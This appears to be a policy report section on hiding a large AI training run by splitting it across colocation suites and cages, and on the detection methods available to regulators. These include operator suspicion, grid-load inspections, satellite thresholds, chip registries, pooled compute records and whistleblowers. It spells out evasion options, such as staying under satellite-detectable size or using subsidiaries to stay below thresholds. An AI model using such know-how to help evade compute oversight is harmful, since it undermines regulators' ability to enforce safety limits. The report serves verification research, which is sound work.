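A developer can do a lot of training in one modest wholesale suite, so it may not need to divide a run. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the latest run by Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, used 11 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system and would take about three months and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than five times the total FLOP for Covenant-72B. A GB200 rack can draw about 130 kilowatts, so the 11 racks would need about 1.4 megawatts. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives December 1, 2026, as the planned end of the main training phase.

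A 30-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 50 megawatts, which would fill two of the six halls that CoreWeave rents from Applied Digital. A developer that could not find 50 megawatts in one place might look for several suites of one to ten megawatts. Legitimate developers face the same shortage of power, and Kryś and colleagues expect the shortage to make distributed training more common.

#### Wholesale suites

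Wholesale space suits the equipment best, because the operator can design a hall for dense, liquid-cooled racks. Wholesale leases suit a single training run less well, because they can last ten years or more. Hut 8's Texas lease works out to about $1.9 million per megawatt each year. After a run of a month or two, a developer would therefore need other work for the space, such as inference or further training.

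A developer could not determine from a market's vacancy rate alone whether it could find suitable suites. If 2% of a 1,000-megawatt market were empty, for example, 20 megawatts would be available, but they might be scattered among many buildings in blocks too small for this purpose. Tenants also often reserve wholesale space before construction ends, so a new building may have no room left when it opens. Low vacancy would therefore be a greater obstacle for a tenant that needs several megawatts in one hall than for one that needs a few cabinets.

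Building size also limits the choice of sites. A one-megawatt tenant would take more than three-quarters of the capacity of the median site in the first European energy returns, so it would normally need a larger building or one that was almost empty. The returns did not show how much capacity a new tenant could rent.

#### Retail cabinets and cages

Retail colocation offers many more places to put a small group of accelerators, but power density limits the choice. Cabinets at many of Cologix's sites cannot power even one server with eight H100s, and a GB200 rack needs more than twice the cooling that Csquare can provide with air. A tenant using ordinary retail space would mostly have to choose older or less dense equipment.

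The number of contracts would also grow quickly, because each cage needs its own power allocation, network connection, deliveries and maintenance. Several cages in one building could work as a single training site if the operator connected them by cable. This would reduce the learning loss but not the number of contracts.

Five one-megawatt suites would hold about as many accelerators as 300 cages with sixteen H100s each. The following comparison treats each suite and cage as a separate training site. It uses the earlier assumptions about power and speed, Epoch AI's estimate of the learning loss, and 16 bytes of memory per parameter.

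| | Five one-megawatt suites | 300 small cages |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| Total power for the equipment | 5 megawatts | 4.8 megawatts |
| Computation in 30 days | About 10²⁵ FLOP | About 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Equivalent computation in an undivided run | About 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Accelerator memory at each site | 80 terabytes | 1.3 terabytes |

The cages would do less than half as much useful training as the suites, although the estimate for 300 sites goes far beyond the experiments behind it. Memory would be a clearer limit. A cage with 1.3 terabytes could hold a full copy of a model with at most about 80 billion parameters, even without leaving room for temporary results. Marin's model uses only 23 billion parameters for any one token, but it has 535 billion in total and would need about 8.6 terabytes. The cages would have to split a model of that size among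 themselves, which would slow training and require more communication between them.

Dividing a large run among a few wholesale suites is therefore more practical, if the developer can find them and accept long leases. If one building had five megawatts free, the developer could put all the machines there and avoid the learning loss altogether.

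## Whether anyone would notice a divided run

Every operator housing part of a divided training run could know that its tenant has AI hardware without any of them learning that the run exists. AI hardware is common in colocation, and one operator's records do not cover its competitors' buildings. The people most likely to connect the sites are the developer's own staff and suppliers who serve it at several of them. Researchers have proposed ways for governments to make the same connection, such as chip registries and pooled records, but none has been publicly tested on a real divided run.

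### Hardware, suspicion and the link between sites

The question of whether operators would notice combines three events:

1. An operator sees that a tenant has AI hardware.
2. An operator becomes suspicious of the tenant.
3. Someone links the sites by finding out that their machines are training one model.

Operators can notice the hardware more easily than they can notice a divided run. The operator of a one-megawatt suite would learn about the accelerators while planning the cooling, and even a cage with sixteen H100s may leave a model number in a delivery record or repair ticket. If a run used twenty one-megawatt suites, each with a different operator, every operator could correctly record about 1,000 accelerators without learning that the run extended beyond its suite.

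Ordinary AI training breaches none of the published contracts, so even an operator that recognized it from power readings would have no reason to be suspicious.

Linking the sites of a divided run requires information about at least two of them. Twenty operators could each suspect their own tenant, but if they all kept quiet, as their confidentiality clauses encourage, nobody would link the sites. People can also link sites without suspecting any tenant. CoreWeave, for example, discloses in its annual report that it operates 43 data centers, but common ownership does not show that machines in two of them are training the same model.

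Rahman warns that even if a regulator found one site, it might be unable to prove that the site belonged to a larger run. Proof would have to come from the software, the network traffic, documents or people.

### The chance that at least one operator becomes suspicious

A run with more sites gives more people a chance to notice something odd. If n operators each have a chance p of becoming suspicious, and these chances are independent, then

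chance that at least one becomes suspicious = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 20 operators and a 5% chance each, the result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Operators | 5% chance each | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

These figures are illustrations, because nobody has published a measurement of p. If each deployment looks like ordinary business, p could be very small, and extra operators would add little to the chance that anyone notices. The number of operators may also be small, since a developer would get more useful training from a few wholesale suites than from hundreds of cages.

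The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Operators would react to many of the same things, such as the tenant's name, payment record and press coverage. Suppose that one tenant in ten has a visible problem, such as an export investigation, which gives each of its operators a 50% chance of becoming suspicious, and that the other nine give no cause for suspicion. Each operator's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 becomes suspicious falls from 64% to about 10%, because only one tenant in ten has anything for them to notice.

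The 64% is only the chance that at least one operator becomes suspicious, which is far from linking the sites to a single run. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least two of the 20 operators become suspicious is 26%, and those two would still have to share their suspicions with each other. Operators would also suspect innocent tenants. If they were suspicious of 5% of ordinary AI customers, 1,000 such customers would produce about 50 false leads, while a run at 20 sites would produce one genuine lead on average.

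### Searching for small sites from the power grid

Parshall studies a search that does not depend on operators. Parshall assumes that a rule requires owners to register any group of chips larger than sixteen H100s, and that a developer hides many groups of that size around the United States. With cooling, each group would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American homes.

A site with its own electricity meter would be fairly easy to find. Most businesses use much less power at night, so their average load is about half of their peak, while a training site runs around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90% of their peak in a typical month, so inspectors could visit the few sites with such steady loads.

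A site that shares a larger building's meter is harder to find. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice the extra load if the host used at least five times as much power as the hidden site, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, completed within two years, would need about 130 groups of sixteen chips. Inspectors who chose hosts at random would need

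inspections per year = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ (2 × d),

where N is the number of possible hosts, S the number of hidden sites, g the desired chance of finding at least one of them within two years, and d the chance that a visit to the right host succeeds. With N = 235,000, S = 130, g = 95% and d = 1, the answer is about 2,700 a year. Inspectors would visit only 2.3% of the hosts in two years, because any one of the 130 sites would be enough. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

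The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If half of the visits to the right host failed, inspectors would need to make twice as many visits. If they did not know the size of the hidden sites, they would need about 6,700 visits a year for the same run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use only 13 groups of 16 chips and require about 24,000 inspections. Parshall also tested a simple screen for unexplained increases in monthly electricity use. It missed 17% to 26% of the sites that the main estimate assumes inspectors would catch, and adding these back nearly doubles the number of random inspections.

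Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, used smart meters and better analysis to cut electricity theft, much of it by cannabis growers, by more than 80%. But in almost all the cases Parshall collected, someone was stealing power or running a business on a household account, so the utility had its own reason to look. A commercial customer that paid its bills would attract attention only if a regulator asked the utility to search.

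### What the grid study leaves open for colocation

Parshall excludes data centers from the 235,000 hosts, assuming that their owners have declared them and that inspectors check them under separate rules. Colocation buildings are data centers, so the result gives no estimate of how likely inspectors are to find part of a run in one. That likelihood would depend on the separate inspections that Parshall takes for granted.

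The grid search works in an office or warehouse because a steady load is unusual there, but such a load is normal in a data center. Sixteen H100s would use about 1% of the capacity of the median site in the first European energy returns. A grid meter outside the building could not separate their load from that of other tenants' servers.

Finding accelerators in a colocation hall would also be weaker evidence of a violation than finding them in a warehouse. Under the rule in the study, an undeclared group of accelerators in a warehouse could itself be evidence of a violation. An inspector in a colocation hall would expect to see accelerators, so they would have to find out what the accelerators were doing and whether machines elsewhere were part of the same run. If only one visit in ten could establish this, the formula would require ten times as many visits.

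Colocation has one advantage for inspectors, who would know the addresses and could ask the operator for floor plans, power records and entry to the halls. But declaring a building does not disclose its tenants' workloads. Parshall suggests that combining grid data with power monitoring inside declared sites could limit how much computing someone could hide there, but leaves this for future work. In colocation, such monitoring would have to cover individual tenants.

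### Satellites and sales records

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that AI data centers are much harder for outsiders to detect below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Above that size, the cooling equipment is distinctive. At one megawatt, a data center can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels, and at 100 kilowatts it fits in a 12-meter container. An image classifier they cite found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

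The 10-megawatt figure comes from that one public study. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that a developer trying to hide a site might conceal a larger one.

A colocation tenant could rent a one-megawatt suite inside a 30-megawatt data center. Satellites could easily identify the data center, but the images would not show how many tenants it has or which of them use AI. A developer renting such a suite could therefore escape satellite detection without hiding any building.

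Sales records fill part of this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. A run on 5,000 chips would use about 0.1% of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI did not trace to a company. Even when the owner is known, a company's total does not show how many chips it has in each building.

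### Who could link the sites

Technicians who travel between sites might notice a divided run. Parshall estimates that sixteen chips need about one hands-on repair a year, so 130 small sites would keep one or two people busy. The developer's own repair staff would know every address they visited. If the developer used remote hands instead, each operator's technicians would see only their own building. An outside maintenance company could serve several sites and link them by customer, although its staff might not know what the machines were computing.

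A hardware seller that ships to all the sites can link them through its invoices. Customs records can also link sites when shipments cross borders, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that governments use these records to trace parts for large AI data centers. But large companies routinely buy servers for many locations, and a developer may buy from several sellers or take over equipment that is already installed.

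Banks see payments to chip suppliers and operators. At the price of Hut 8's Texas lease, 20 one-megawatt suites would cost about $38 million a year, which should be easy to find in a company's accounts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies use financial records to detect chip rentals and hiring. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, of which only two include financial intelligence, while seven include a register of chip locations. A bank could show that one company paid for all the suites, but would have little reason to find this odd.

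A network carrier has the best chance of seeing the sites work together, because it may serve both ends of a connection. According to Kryś and colleagues, the amount of data a group of computers exchanges and the addresses they contact might reveal a divided run, but spotting one would be difficult unless providers shared information. Rahman thinks traffic monitoring is likely to be ineffective, because encryption hides the content and some training methods need only modest connections. A carrier's records are therefore better evidence that two sites are connected than of what the sites are doing.

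All these companies know the developer as a customer, but only people inside the project, or a regulator with access to the machines, would normally know that the sites are training one model.

### Pooling operators' records

Researchers use the word "structuring" for dividing a training run to stay below a limit. It is also the name of a banking offense. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer who splits a larger sum into small deposits to avoid the report is guilty of structuring, even if the money is legal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 100,000 H100s spread among 20 data centers. A rule that covered only data centers with 100,000 H100s would miss all 20.

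Banks send their reports to one government agency, which can combine them. Cloud companies have no equivalent, and Ansari notes that a customer can spread its computing over several providers or countries. One proposal in Ansari's paper would have each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at data or code.

An example shows why the totals would need to be pooled. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the assumptions used earlier, one H100 performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the threshold corresponds to about 3.5 million H100-hours. Suppose a tenant has 1,000 H100s with each of 20 operators for 30 days:

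| | H100-hours in 30 days | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One operator's site | 720,000 | 21% |
| All 20 sites together | 14.4 million | 415% |

If each operator issued a warning at 50% of the threshold, no operator would issue one during the month. A regulator with all 20 records would see the total reach 50% in less than four days.

The total would show only how much computing the chips could have done. A cloud company with 20,000 H100s would exceed the threshold every week or so, even if it used them only to answer chatbot requests. Pooled records are therefore a way to choose whom to question. They would work better if they included cloud providers' records. A developer could rent computers from several cloud companies, which the colocation operators' records would list as unrelated tenants.

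Dividing a run also differs from splitting bank deposits in other ways. Banks count money exactly, while most colocation operators could estimate a tenant's FLOP only roughly. Developers also have honest reasons to divide a run, such as a shortage of power at any one site, so a structuring offense for computing would have to be limited to people who do it to avoid a legal duty, as the banking offense is. The European threshold already counts a model's total training computation wherever it takes place, so dividing a run makes a violation harder to find but does not remove the developer's duties.

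Operators and tenants could object that a central database would reveal companies' plans to officials, and to anyone who stole it. The anonymous tenant identifiers proposed for European energy reports would reduce that risk, and officials could ask for a tenant's name only when its combined total passed a threshold. This would protect most tenants, but a developer could stay under the threshold by using several subsidiaries with separate identifiers. To link them, a regulator would also need ownership records, and records from other countries if the sites were in more than one.

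### Chip registries

A registry that recorded the owner and location of every AI chip would link sites without operators having to share customer files. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. They argue that a government could hide a site with 5,000 chips, that more than 80% of data center power goes to other kinds of computing, and that fewer than 20 factories make the chips. Rahman adds that a divided run needs more chips than an undivided one for the same result, so it is harder to supply from the few chips that a good registry would miss.

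For colocation, the registry would mainly help by listing every building where a company has chips, even when different operators own the buildings. The registry would still name the chips' owner rather than their user, so at Denton it would list only CoreWeave. It would also depend on honest reports of sales and moves, unless the chips could provide proof of their location.

Some proposed chips would do this by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so the reply limits the distance:

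maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometers. That would often show that the chip had not left the country, but not which colocation building it was in. Scher and Thiergart count this imprecision as a privacy benefit, since a chip could reveal only its general location. They consider the main security problem to be theft of a chip's secret key, because whoever had the key could imitate the chip from somewhere else.

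A registry would be expensive to set up, particularly for the millions of chips already in use, and companies would dislike disclosing where they keep their chips. It would also be incomplete if some countries refused to join. Koopmanschap and Barten reply to this last point that production is concentrated enough to monitor, because only three companies make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. Their answer is convincing for new chips if the countries that host these companies cooperate, but it helps much less with chips already sold.

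### Registration above sixteen H100-equivalents

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest of these rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips with more capacity than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, and they accept drawbacks that a less worried government might not.

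Sixteen H100s alone would take about two and a half years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, under the assumptions used earlier. Many small groups together could do it much sooner, so the law's definition also covers chips in different places that are "networked to perform workloads together". Twenty small cages sharing a run would therefore count as one large cluster, but someone would still have to discover that they are connected.

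The treaty also counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, and gives three eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example. Read literally, this means that two unrelated tenants in a colocation building, each with two such servers, would each be at the limit but would together exceed it. The operator might be the only company that knew about both, so it would probably have to count every tenant's accelerators. The rule would require operators to learn more than any current reporting duty does.

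The draft also limits memory to that of sixteen H100s, and Rahman likewise recommends combining the two kinds of limit. With less memory, each site can hold only a smaller model, which makes a large run less efficient. Parshall estimates that the memory limit raises the number of small sites needed from 131 to 298 for 10²⁶ FLOP, and from about 1,300 to 34,000 for 10²⁷ FLOP. More sites would mean more contracts, more repairs and more people who know something about the run.

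Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues reply that few individuals own that much hardware, and that a higher limit would make it easier to divide a prohibited run. They accept that their agreement would mean giving up some useful AI, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of sensitive information. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. The agreement would start with the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues expect to persuade or pressure most other countries to join. Unless both joined, a developer could move its sites to a country outside the agreement.

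### Separating AI from other computing

Inspections would be simpler if AI hardware were kept in separate, monitored halls. A colocation operator could offer such halls, and accelerators elsewhere in its buildings would then stand out. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or other support for owners of small numbers of AI chips who move them into large data centers.

Some tenants would find it hard to separate their machines. A bank might run fraud detection on accelerators beside its payment servers because it needs answers within milliseconds. Small operators could also lose customers to the few sites with approved halls. But separation would help protect privacy, since inspectors would not need to enter halls that held only hospital records or government systems.

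Separate halls would still contain both training and inference. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the outside connections of some groups of chips, so that the chips can send text to users but cannot exchange training updates efficiently. Operators such as Cologix, which already route tenants' connections through their own rooms, could help enforce such limits. But low-communication training has made the updates much smaller. A limit strict enough to stop this kind of training might also interfere with services that send images or video, and would have to cover every route out of the cage.

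### Tenant declarations

A declaration is the cheapest of these measures. An operator or regulator could ask each tenant how many accelerators it has, whether it trains models and whether any run extends to other sites. Honest tenants would disclose which of their work at separate sites belongs to the same run, which no operator can find out alone. A dishonest tenant could lie, but the lie might be easier to punish later than the run itself.

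Checking the answers is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into confirming that declared work is genuine and checking that no large amount of computing went undeclared. Inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work on trusted computers, then compare the declared total with what the chips could have done. Suppose a tenant with 1,000 H100s documents 680,000 of the 720,000 H100-hours in a 30-day month. In the remaining 40,000, the chips could have performed about 10²³ FLOP.

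That remainder might be acceptable at one site, but similar remainders at 20 sites would total about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the draft treaty's limit. An inspector would therefore have to add up the remainders across all of a tenant's sites, which would again require records from every operator.

Tenants would worry that inspectors could steal their models or data, so Baker and colleagues propose confidential methods of analysis. They would check only workloads that use thousands of chips over several months, which would exclude a single small cage unless someone had already connected it to others. Much of the equipment still needs development, and inspectors in one country could not demand access to a tenant's sites in another without an agreement between the two countries.

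### Whistleblowers and rewards

A member of the developer's staff might know about the hardware, the purpose and all the sites, and could reveal the whole run in one report. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If 30 people knew about an illegal run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there would be a 45% chance of at least one report. Carefully chosen colleagues with a shared loyalty would probably be less likely to report. Rahman points out that longer runs give whistleblower programs and inspections more time to work.

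Operators' staff could also report what they see, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists contractors and local residents among possible whistleblowers. These people would usually know about only one site. A technician who reports a cage full of accelerators in good faith might be describing a legal business. Such reports would be most useful to an agency that could compare them with chip records or reports from other buildings.

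Potential whistleblowers may have signed confidentiality agreements, rivals may make false accusations, and a government that supports a secret project may punish anyone who reports it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends legal protection and anonymous channels, which address some of these problems. It also proposes research into a far more intrusive measure, lie detection in interviews with high-risk researchers and some officials. Baker and colleagues warn that this technology could be abused, and favor narrow programs in which staff report to authorities instead of the public.

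Rewards could encourage more reports, but their size would depend on the penalties, and a divided run that broke no law would bring no penalty to share. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a similar formula would pay at most $300,000 for one violation. Many senior AI engineers earn more than that in a year and would risk their careers by reporting. A much larger reward might persuade some of them, but it would also attract more weak or false claims.
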